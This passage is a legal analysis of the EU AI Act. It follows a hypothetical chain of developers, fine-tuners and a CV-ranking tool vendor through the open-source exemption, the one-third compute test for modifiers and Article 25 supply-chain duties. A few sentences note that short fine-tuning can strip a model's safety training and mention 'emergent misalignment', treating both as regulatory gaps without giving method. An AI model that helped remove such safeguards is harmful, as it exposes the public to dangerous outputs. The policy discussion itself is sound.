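The weakness is that people can learn how a model behaves from its weights only by testing it, and can learn very little about how the developer made it. Lawmakers conceded this about training data when they still required a summary of it for open models. *Open source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, criticises the Act's definition as minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. It also warns of "open washing", in which companies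 present restricted models as open, and names LLaMA and Mistral 7B-Instruct. The guidelines largely address this problem for Llama, since calling a model open does not earn the exemption. Mistral 7B-Instruct is an odd example, because Mistral released it under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. The complaint about training data is stronger, although the summary can be informative when a developer fills it in properly, as the good grades for the open models Apertus and SmolLM3 suggest.

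Testing is a bigger gap, because no remaining duty covers it. An exempt developer does not have to document its evaluation results for anyone, so D loses its argument for seeing them. If many companies build on the same open model, each may have to repeat tests the developer has already run. Lawmakers could have kept this one requirement with little added burden on developers, who usually test their models before release.

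The exemption also limits what D can complain about. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies like D report a model provider for breaching Articles 53 to 55. D could complain that A had published no training summary, or that A's licence did not qualify for the exemption. But if A is exempt, it would break no rule by refusing to explain how it tested for bias, so D could not complain about that.

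### The exemption in the example chain

Suppose A released its model under Apache 2.0, charges nothing for it and describes its architecture, uses and limitations on the model's page. Unless the Commission designates the model, A is exempt and has to produce only the copyright policy and the training summary. If A had instead chosen a non-commercial licence, it would have to give information to companies that want to build the model into their systems, even though the licence would forbid most of them to sell those systems.

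B is probably not a provider, in which case it needs no exemption. Apache 2.0 would allow B to publish its version under a non-commercial licence, and doing so would not give B any documentation duties under the Act or affect A's exemption. If B had trained on more than about 5 trillion tokens, it would be a provider on the Commission's rough test. To be exempt, it would then have to meet the conditions in Article 53(2) itself, including the one on licensing.

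C is even less likely to need the exemption, partly because a volunteer may not be acting commercially. The Hugging Face guide cites the Commission's general guidance on product law, under which occasional supplies by hobbyists do not normally count as business. Regularity and intention both matter, so a volunteer who uploads hundreds of compressed models a year is more likely to count as a business than one who uploads a single file, even if neither charges.

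A's exemption does not reduce D's duties, because D sells a high-risk system and must meet all the duties that apply to it. D may therefore have a reason to prefer a less openly licensed model if that model's developer provides better documentation.

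## When a later party becomes the provider of a model

A general-purpose model can get a new provider after its release if a later party changes it significantly, or if a company builds it into a product for the EU market even though the developer has excluded the EU. In the example chain, whether anyone has to document what B did to A's model depends on the rules on significant change.

### What the Act leaves open

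The AI Act has an article on companies that substantially modify a high-risk system, but it addresses modifications of general-purpose models only in two recitals. Recital 97 mentions that developers may modify or fine-tune these models into new ones, and recital 109 limits a provider's duties after a modification to the modification itself. Neither recital identifies who has those duties or sets a minimum size for the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes the European Commission's guidelines as an attempt to fill these gaps.

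Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025) that Recital 109 has two possible readings. On the first, only the original developer has duties, and only for changes it makes itself. On the second, anyone who fine-tunes a model may become a provider. Hacker and Holweg prefer the second, partly because the original developer often does not know that somebody has fine-tuned its model. They give the example of an organisation that trains a highly capable model on hate speech. On the first reading, neither the organisation nor the original developer would have to assess the risks of the resulting chatbot.

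### The one-third line

The European Commission also believes that someone who modifies a model can become a provider, but only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the rough test in paragraph 60 of its guidelines, a change qualifies if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A's training run took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for its model is a third of that, or about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. B's fine-tuning took about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the threshold. B would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed it. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so that number cancels out, and the test is whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

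The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The April 2025 draft set a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. A modifier of A's model would have crossed it after training on about 60 billion tokens.

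The Commission expects a modification above the new threshold to change the model enough to matter to regulators and to companies that build on it. It also expects such a modification to use enough data to justify a copyright policy and a training summary. It concedes that few modifications may be this large yet and calls the test "primarily forward-looking", because modifiers may use more compute in future.

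Some evidence suggests that later parties could cross the threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that the later stages of training may have accounted for 40% of all the compute used for o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, or two thirds of the compute used in the earlier stages. A company that did the same amount of work on another company's model would be well over the threshold.

The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) when practical experience or changes in technology make it necessary. In May 2026, the guidelines' page still offered only the version of 18 July 2025.

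### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier often cannot look up how much compute the original developer used, because the minimum list of information for downstream companies does not include it. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, paragraph 61 sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22), or a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk.

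If A has published its token count, B can estimate A's compute and use the main rule. Otherwise B's threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it would cross after training on about 0.7 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A company that trained A's model on 1 trillion tokens, perhaps to adapt it to another language, could therefore count as a provider only because A had not published its token count.

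The fallback also brings back the problem that the relative line was meant to solve. The table shows how many tokens it takes to cross each line for three models, each originally trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Original compute known | Original compute unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 5 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| 8 billion | 5 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| 70 billion | 5 trillion | 0.08 trillion |

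For the largest of these models, a modifier that does not know the original compute becomes a provider after training on about 80 billion tokens. On chips as fast as those assumed earlier for A's training run, this would take about 23,000 chip-hours, compared with A's 500,000. Many companies could afford that, so the fallback may create more new providers than the main rule. Most of them would be modifying large models whose developers disclose little.

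### What a new provider must do

A company that modifies a model enough to become its provider has to document only its own changes. Its technical file and its information for downstream companies cover the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover the data it used to make it. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, argues that these duties are manageable because companies usually need the same records for other purposes.

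The age of the original model probably makes no difference to when a later company's duties start. If A had released its model in 2024, it would have until August 2027 to comply. But as Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) interprets the rules, a company that significantly changed the model in 2026 would have duties for its own changes straight away.

The new provider has much heavier duties if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The new provider must notify the Commission, stating its compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining its method, and must meet all the other duties for such models. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

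Few companies are likely to be in this position. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier would need to use more than 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a new model that would be presumed to have systemic risk.

### Models whose developers have excluded the EU

A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product for the EU market, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the product is. The developer is then the model's provider, even if it never meant to do business in the EU. This does not apply if the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products meant for the EU. In that case, the company that brings the product to the EU is the provider of both the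 model and the product.

The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act, and this rule ensures that someone is always responsible for compliance. But if A had excluded the EU, D would find it almost impossible to comply. Recital 109 would not limit D's duties, because D has not modified the model, so D would have to describe A's training methods, compute and energy use, and publish a summary of training text it had never seen. By contrast, a company that retrained A's model on 6 trillion tokens would have to document only those tokens.

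D could not rely on the open-source exemption either, because a licence that forbids use in the EU does not let everyone use the model. D would probably be breaking the licence too. The Commission's concession on missing information covers only models released before August 2025, and the guidelines offer no similar concession to a company in D's position. D would be wise to choose another model or get A's agreement and records before selling anything.

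D would have to check the licence for A's original model, as well as the pages for B's and C's versions, to find out whether it has this problem. C might have copied B's description without noticing that A had excluded the EU. The guidelines give no sample wording for an exclusion, so D might also have to guess whether a remark such as "not intended for European users" is clear enough.

The rule does not address someone who only uploads an excluded model to a public site that Europeans can use. A volunteer who did this would not fit the definition of a provider, because they neither developed the model nor had it developed. A would have a good argument that it was not the provider either. The model might then have no provider in the EU until a company like D built a product with it.

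### Changes that use little compute

Compression like C's can make a model much less accurate without counting towards the compute test, because simply rounding the weights uses no training compute. The general test covers any significant change in capabilities, including a loss. In theory, C could therefore become a provider by compressing a model so severely that it lost most of its abilities. That would be a strange result, and the guidelines mention quantisation only as something a developer may do to its own model.

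Merging is harder to classify. Most merges combine versions of the same original model, such as B's version and another company's fine-tuned version of A's model. Both versions build on A's training run, and the work that distinguishes them is probably far below the threshold.

But somebody might average A's weights with those of a compatible model that another developer trained separately with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The averaging would take minutes on an ordinary computer. If only the averaging counts as the modification, the person merging the models falls far below the one-third threshold. If the other model's training counts too, that person has added compute equal to more than 80% of A's and is a provider. The guidelines require developers to include the training behind merged weights when they estimate a model's cumulative compute, the figure used to identify systemic risk, but do not apply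 this rule to the one-third test. Counting only the averaging seems more natural, because the person merging the models carried out neither training run, but it would leave a quite different model without a new provider.

The removal of safety training matters more. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making chemical weapons, and a short fine-tuning run can undo much of that training. Hacker and Holweg also warn of "emergent misalignment", in which even very little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly.

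If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission could decide that removing its safeguards significantly changed that risk, even if the fine-tuning used little compute, because the one-third threshold is only indicative. However, the guidelines do not discuss such a case. They make an explicit exception for models whose compute is a poor guide to how general they are, but none for modifiers. The Commission's reason for giving duties to large modifiers also suggests that it expects the original provider to foresee the effects of smaller changes. That is fair to expect of a company that publishes the weights of a very capable model, since people will obviously try to remove its safeguards.

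Removing the safeguards from a less capable model, such as A's, might not meet even the general test. A model that stops refusing requests has not necessarily become more capable or more general, and systemic risk concerns only the most capable models.

Bias raises the same difficulty. If B's fine-tuning taught the model to rank applicants with foreign names too low, the change could do serious harm in D's tool without altering the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk in the Act's sense. B would then not be a provider even if the Commission ignored compute.

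### Changes by several parties and through an API

Several parties can together transform a model even if each one's change is below the threshold for becoming a provider. If five companies in turn each trained A's model on 3 trillion tokens, each would use a fifth of A's compute, and together they would use as much as A did. None would be a provider under the rough test, and none would have to document its work. Comparing each company's compute with the total used for the version it received, instead of for A's original, would only raise the threshold for the later companies.

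The guidelines do not specify whether to add up several rounds of training by the same company. The Commission would have good reason to add them up, because otherwise a company could avoid provider status by dividing one large modification into smaller ones.

The threshold for systemic risk makes this gap more serious. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is enough for the presumption of systemic risk, but the second company has used less than a third of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg report that the April 2025 draft covered this situation by making the modifier a provider when the combined compute first passed 10^25 FLOP. They approved because the rule stopped companies from splitting up the work to avoid the heavier duties. The final guidelines' section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only original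 models already classified as having systemic risk. The general presumption at 10^25 FLOP still applies to the modified model, but it is unclear which company would have to notify the Commission.

Many companies fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. They send training data to the developer through an application programming interface (API), and the developer trains a customised version on its own computers and runs it for them. The Commission explains in a footnote that it depends on the case whether the developer or the customer has modified the model, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

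If A offered such a service and kept the weights, this factor would point to A as the modifier. B's version would then be part of the lifecycle of A's model, so A would have to keep the model's documentation up to date and B could not become a provider by modifying it. But B would have chosen the data and ordered the change for its own purposes, and A might know very little about either. It would also be odd for A to describe confidential data belonging to hundreds of customers in a public training summary. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes uncertainty about who has a provider's duties in such complex arrangements to gaps in the Act's definitions.

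### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a second test. Their main criticism is that the compute used to change a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the change makes it. Their article discusses the April 2025 draft, but this criticism applies equally to the final guidelines. In *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), CERRE makes a similar point about the Act's other compute thresholds, which it expects to become less reliable as fine-tuning and small specialised models improve.

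They considered two simpler approaches first. Regulators could treat every fine-tuned version as a substantial modification until thorough testing showed that its risks had not materially changed. This would fit the Act's focus on risk, but many small companies could not do the testing. Alternatively, regulators could rely on compute alone, which would be clear and cheap to apply but would miss small changes with large effects.

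Their own proposal, "compute and consequence scanning", combines the compute threshold with a structured review of who might be harmed by a modification and how. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the review revealed a major new risk. The heavier duties for models with systemic risk would apply only if the modification changed that risk. The table compares the likely results with those of the Commission's numerical test.

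| Change | One-third line alone | Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Not a provider | Not a provider, unless it creates a major risk |
| Small fine-tune on well-chosen industrial data | Not a provider | Usually not a provider |
| Small fine-tune on biased data | Not a provider | Provider |
| Training on human ratings of the model's answers | Depends on the compute used | Usually a provider |
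| Removing safeguards by changing the weights | Usually not a provider | Provider |

They treat distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as creating a new model. Their list does not include merging or compression, so C's position would depend on its own review of the consequences.

Whether B is a provider would depend on its training data. If B had trained the model on a company's past hiring decisions, a review should have revealed the danger of discrimination, and B would be a provider despite using so little compute. If B had used general business correspondence, it might not have thought of recruitment. Reviewers can find only the risks they have in mind, and B does not know that D will build a tool for ranking CVs.

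The review would also be harder to supervise than a compute estimate. Each modifier would judge its own work and have a clear interest in finding no major risk, and even honest reviewers could disagree about what counts as major. Direct measurement might help. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing the original and modified models' ability profiles or their answers to individual questions, as well as indirect measures such as the compute and data used for the change. The European Commission (2025) lists this work among the studies that informed the guidelines, but its numerical test for modifiers uses only compute. Comparing answers could reveal changes made by B or C that a compute estimate would miss, if somebody chose the right questions and ran the tests.

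Hacker and Holweg recommend similar comparisons to find out who caused a problem. If A's original model treats foreign names fairly and B's version does not, B's fine-tuning is the likely cause. They propose a voluntary public store of original models so that others can run such tests. They also propose a register in which modifiers could record their changes. For an openly released model, D can already run the comparison if it knows which version B started from.

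The legal basis for this approach is weaker than the argument for better testing. It rests on an analogy with Article 25, which covers high-risk systems and not general-purpose models, and a court might conclude that lawmakers left models out on purpose. The analogy is also extended to branding, so B would become the provider if it put its company name on A's model, but not if it used an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". This branding rule is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that a modifier becomes a provider only through a significant change.

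They also suggest replacing the present rule, which gives modifiers either all of a provider's duties or none, with duties that depend on how much they change the model. Those making substantial changes would have to assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change. Those making minor changes would not have to test the model beforehand, but would have to review the likely consequences and document what they did. Small companies could use templates. This seems to suit the example chain better than the present rule, because it would produce some record of B's work, and perhaps of C's, without treating either as the developer of a new model.

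Simply making B a provider under the current Act might achieve less. If B released its version under Apache 2.0 and met the other conditions for the open-source exemption, it would need only a copyright policy and a public summary of its billion tokens. D might at least learn from the summary what kinds of sources B had used.

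## Who is responsible when a model is built into a high-risk system

A company that builds a model into a high-risk AI system is responsible for the whole system, including the parts it did not make. In the example chain, that company is D, which sells the CV-ranking tool. Article 25 of the AI Act sets out when this responsibility passes to someone else and what help D can expect from its suppliers.

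### What D must produce

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. The Act makes an exception for systems that only perform a preparatory task, but D's tool would not qualify, even if it only sorts CVs before a person chooses. The exception never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is profiling. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect. Releasing the tool under an open-source licence would not exempt D either, because the Act's general exclusion for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

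From December 2027, D must have a quality management system, instructions for E, a design that lets people oversee the tool, and a technical file showing that the tool meets the Act's requirements. D must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the requirements. For recruitment tools, the provider does this without an outside body. D then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

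Several other duties are hard to meet without help from suppliers. Schnurr has proposed what suppliers might share for each, and the right-hand column of the table applies those proposals to the example chain.

| Duty | What D must do | What D would want from others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the tool's life | Risks that A and B found, and what they did about them |
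| Data governance (Article 10) | Use relevant, representative data and check them for bias | Make-up of the training data, known gaps, results of bias tests |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Make the tool log events automatically | Logs from the host, if D rents access to a model |
| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and keep it up | Test methods and results, known weaknesses |
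| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect and analyse evidence of how the tool performs | Notice of newly discovered faults and fixes |
| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Report, investigate and correct them | Notice of incidents in other products using the same model |

It is unclear how much of the data governance duty applies to D, whose tool contains a model trained entirely by others. Article 10 requires suitable training, validation and testing data for systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models", but only suitable testing data for systems developed without such techniques. On a strict reading, D would have to show that A's 15 trillion tokens and B's billion were suitable for judging job applicants, which it could not do without seeing them. On a lenient reading, D needs only suitable testing data. The lenient reading is more practical, but nobody would then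 have to show that the training data behind the rankings were suitable for recruitment.

The Digital Omnibus lightened some of these duties. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may use a simplified form for the technical file. They may also scale their quality management to their size, as long as they keep the rigour the Act requires.

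The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which allows providers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. D can test for bias against foreign names by putting different names on otherwise identical CVs, so it would struggle to justify using real applicants' ethnic origin for this. If D did use such data, it could not send the data to B to find out whether the fine-tuning had caused the bias, because Article 4a forbids giving other parties access.

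D also has few technical standards to follow. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply. Unless the other standards arrive in time, D will have to show in its own way that it complies on matters such as data and accuracy.

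### What E must do

E has fewer duties, listed on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page, and most of them depend on what D has written. E must use the tool according to D's instructions, monitor how it works, and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. To the extent that E controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

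E must inform applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. Before using such a system on its own staff, it must inform them and their representatives. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU database, and may not use it if it isn't. Both D and E must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since the Omnibus they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

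Suppose E has followed the instructions but notices that applicants with foreign names rarely reach the interview stage. If this gives E reason to think the tool presents a risk as the Act defines it, E must stop using the tool and inform D and the national authority without undue delay. If E identifies a serious incident, it must inform D first, and immediately. Article 26 does not require E to tell A, B or C, whom E does not know. Schnurr therefore recommends that agreements between companies let information flow up the chain as well as down.

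### When someone else becomes the provider

Article 25(1) describes three events that make a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page reproduces the article with its 2026 amendments.

| Event | What it starts from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebranding | A high-risk system already on the market or in use | A staffing agency puts its own name on D's tool |
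| Substantial modification | A high-risk system already on the market or in use, which stays high-risk | E adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos |
| New purpose | A system already on the market or in use that was not high-risk | A company turns a general chatbot into a CV-ranking tool |

For rebranding, the article allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently. The agency could sell the tool under its own name and agree that D will keep the provider's duties. The article has no such wording for the other two events.

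All three events require an existing system, so none can happen to a model file alone. Whether B or C becomes the provider of A's model depends on whether they changed it significantly, which the Commission judges by its one-third rule. D is the provider because it developed the tool, not through Article 25.

The help a company can get depends on how it became the provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that rents access to a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. This company has given an existing system a new purpose, so Article 25(2) requires the system's first provider to help it. D's tool might do the same job, but D built it from a model file, so D can rely only on the weaker provision in Article 25(4).

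A system's use can also drift towards a high-risk purpose without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose E licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Its HR staff first ask it for summaries of CVs and later for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and degrees, but still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this would make E a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. The comparisons seem more likely than the summaries to make E a provider, because the assistant's selection of differences can influence who gets an interview. Until there is guidance, E would be wise to tell its HR staff which uses it allows.

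### What counts as a substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then needs a new assessment. If D makes the change, D does the assessment and remains the provider. If E makes it, E becomes the provider of a tool whose design records it may never have seen. Under the Blue Guide, the European Commission's guide to EU product law, a company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, which reduces the work somewhat.

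Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the tool to assess employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos from candidates. Unless the original assessment covered these changes, they are probably substantial, which would make the retailer the provider. If the new feature judged candidates' emotions, the retailer would have a more serious problem, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace.

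Schnurr also describes four smaller changes and leaves their status open. The table applies them to D's tool.

| Change | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| E uses the tool for all its jobs instead of entry-level ones | D tested it only on entry-level applicants | The purpose is still recruitment |
| E regularly retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between groups of applicants | D may have planned for retraining |
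| E changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | D supplied these settings for customers to adjust |
| D replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Accuracy may change significantly | D may have planned for replacements |

The answer often depends on what D wrote in its original assessment. As Schnurr points out, this gives providers a strategic choice, since a broad first assessment means fewer new ones later. A sentence like "We may update the model from time to time" should not be enough, because it doesn't describe the effects of an update. D could instead commit to replacing C's file only with a model that passes the same accuracy tests and gives CVs that differ only in the name scores within a fixed margin of each other. Similarly, under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after its release are not substantial modifications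 if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

To make the definition easier to apply, Schnurr recommends that the AI Office publish general criteria, such as whether a change adds functions with new risks or significantly affects accuracy or bias. The office could also list the places where changes occur, from the model itself to prompts, safeguards and human oversight, and give examples of changes that do and do not meet the definition. EU guidance on medical device software combines such examples with a flowchart. Under draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, one consideration is whether an update creates risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. D's engineers would probably find the examples more useful than the criteria.

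Schnurr thinks routine updates should generally not count as substantial modifications, and suggests a periodic review of whether many small updates together amount to one. The review would take providers time, but without it D could transform its tool through monthly adjustments and never assess it again. The Commission's rules on modified models have the same weakness when several parties each make a change below the threshold.

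Even a periodic review of D's own updates would miss changes that happen elsewhere. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different vendor, to raise the alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The alarm system adjusts its thresholds to the risk score. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those used to validate it and may work less well. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, because the definition applies to each system separately. The same could happen if E fed D's rankings into another company's interview-scheduling system.

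### What the first provider must hand over

Under Article 25(2), the first provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system" after any of the three events. If E modifies its own copy of the tool, D presumably remains responsible for the copies its other customers use.

The first provider must still cooperate closely with the new one. The original Act already required it to supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Omnibus shows what lawmakers added in 2026. Where relevant, the first provider must now:

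- make available enough technical documentation to assess compliance with a provider's duties;
- inform the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

If E became the provider by adding video analysis, D would therefore have to disclose, for instance, that its tool had ranked people with career breaks too low in tests. D would also have to let E run its own tests. Article 25(5) keeps trade secrets protected, so D could probably provide a test account without sharing its source code.

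None of this applies if the first provider has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". D cannot sensibly use this exception, because its tool is already high-risk. The exception suits the vendor of a general chatbot. If the vendor clearly rules out high-risk uses, it does not have to help companies that turn the chatbot into a recruitment tool.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, a provider could not avoid high-risk status just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or overall presentation promote them. Any limits would have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would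 treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose.

If a chatbot vendor's terms forbid use in recruitment but its website shows a manager shortlisting applicants with the chatbot, the chatbot would be a high-risk system under the draft, and the vendor would have all of D's duties. A company that then used the chatbot to rank CVs might remain a deployer, because the new-purpose rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The draft concerns classification and does not interpret the exception in Article 25(2), but a regulator that rejected the vendor's disclaimer when classifying the chatbot would be unlikely to accept it under that exception.

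Together, the two rules could give vendors of general products a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses consistently, since failing to exclude them could make a product high-risk. The exclusion would also free vendors from having to help a company that later built a recruitment tool on their product. That company would have the duties of a provider but no right to the first provider's documents under Article 25(2).

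The draft is not binding and may change. The consultation on it closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance services, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In a footnote, the Commission also promises separate guidelines on Article 25. Neither the final version nor the Article 25 guidelines had appeared by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists guidelines on substantial modification among its plans for 2026.

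### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) applies to D's relationship with its suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies something used or integrated in it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements.

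The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply, which already included systems, tools, services, components and processes. D therefore no longer has to rely on the argument that a model is a component.

Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under an open-source licence do not need an agreement, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model. If D also used a small open model that only transcribes recorded interviews, the model's developer would be exempt as long as the model counts as a component. It seems to count, because the exemption covers "components, other than general-purpose AI models", which would make little sense if models were never components. Somebody could still argue otherwise, because the Omnibus lists models separately from components.

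This exemption does not cover A, because A's model is a general-purpose model. The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) allows A to release its model without preparing any documentation for D, yet Article 25(4) seems to require A to agree in writing on the information D needs. The Apache licence is a written text that applies to both of them, but it does not commit A to assisting D, and it disclaims all warranties.

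It is not even clear that A is the right party. D downloaded its file from C, so C is the supplier in the ordinary sense, but C is a volunteer who knows only how the compression worked. The article does not specify whether it also covers the supplier's own suppliers, here B and A.

If nobody signs anything, D is worse off than A, because D must show that its tool complies before selling it. It has several ways to improve its position:

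- It could ask A for an agreement, or buy a support contract if A offers one.
- It could download A's original model and do its own fine-tuning and compression, which would remove B and C from the chain.
- It could switch to a commercial supplier that is willing to sign.

All of these options take time or money. Switching to a commercial supplier would also favour large vendors with legal departments over open developers, which is not what lawmakers intended when they exempted open models.

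Model terms could help if A could accept them once for everybody, for example by publishing a signed version on the model's page. A would then have to write down only once what it had tested and whom to contact about faults. It is uncertain whether such a public offer would count as a written agreement with D.

### Schnurr's proposals for sharing information

Schnurr's two CERRE papers, both from June 2026, cover the same ground as the guidelines the Commission has promised. The one on information sharing compares two ways D could get the information it needs. In a bilateral arrangement, D makes a separate agreement with every supplier. In a chain-based arrangement, D deals only with its direct suppliers, and each of them gets information from its own suppliers.

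Schnurr acknowledges that the wording of Article 25(4) suggests bilateral agreements but prefers the chain, because D cannot sign a contract with a company it cannot identify. If D rented A's model from a cloud company, for example, it would ask the cloud company for A's bias tests, and the cloud company would ask A. This works only if the cloud company's contract with A entitles it to an answer. Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) barely addresses this and asks for further guidance.

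The most contentious proposal is that a supplier should have duties under Article 25(4) only if it has a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system. Suppliers could also exclude high-risk use in their terms, unless they knew about the use and had accepted it. Schnurr fears that rules meant for high-risk systems would otherwise apply to suppliers of ordinary digital services who did not know how their products were being used.

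Suppliers could also refuse some requests. D would be entitled only to information it needs to meet a specific duty under the Act, and suppliers whose products affect the risks of D's tool more would have to provide more of it. For example, D could ask A for the results of bias tests because of D's data governance duty, but it could demand the source code of A's training software only if it named a duty that requires it. Schnurr argues that large numbers of vague requests would be expensive for suppliers with many customers and would delay answers to legitimate requests.

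The proposed channel for information depends on how sensitive it is:

| Information | Channel |
|---|---|
| A model's purpose, main functions and version | Publication |
| Performance and test procedures | Directly to D, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary |
| Data sourcing, internal procedures and security weaknesses | A regulator or a trusted third party |

An independent laboratory might settle a dispute over bias tests by checking A's results and confirming them to D without revealing A's data. D would have to trust the laboratory, but at present it can rely only on its own tests. Sending information to a regulator instead of D is harder, because Article 25(4) frames the duty as one owed to the high-risk provider. Schnurr admits that the article contains no separate legal basis for doing so.

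Schnurr also distinguishes between "push", in which a supplier sends information unprompted, and "pull", in which the high-risk provider asks for it. Agreements should include both. D needs push for security faults, since it cannot ask about a fault it doesn't know about, and pull when a rejected applicant complains, because only D knows what it needs to find out. But A can send warnings only to users it knows, so in the example chain D would have to keep checking A's page.

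### The case against requiring a direct contract

CERRE states that the series containing both papers received "support and/or input" from several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but that these companies are not responsible for the contents and Schnurr's views are personal. Regulators and civil society groups also took part in the closed meetings on the drafts. The direct-contract condition would still suit suppliers of models and cloud services. Some of the other recommendations are against their interests, such as the one that a disclaimer should not protect a supplier who knew what its customer was doing.

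The direct-contract condition is doubtful mainly because Article 25(4) does not contain it. The article requires the two parties to make an agreement. If the duty arose only once they had a contract about the high-risk system, a supplier could avoid it by declining to sign one.

The open-source exemption also suggests that suppliers can have duties without a direct contract. Lawmakers deliberately excluded general-purpose models from the exemption, even though people usually download open models without negotiating with the developer. If suppliers without a direct contract had no duties, this exclusion would have made almost no difference.

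The 2026 amendments strengthen this argument. Lawmakers rewrote Article 25(2) and the main part of Article 25(4) in the same regulation. They kept an opt-out for first providers that rule out high-risk use but did not give suppliers a similar one. Schnurr notes the difference and would fill the gap through interpretation, but a court might well conclude that lawmakers left the gap on purpose.

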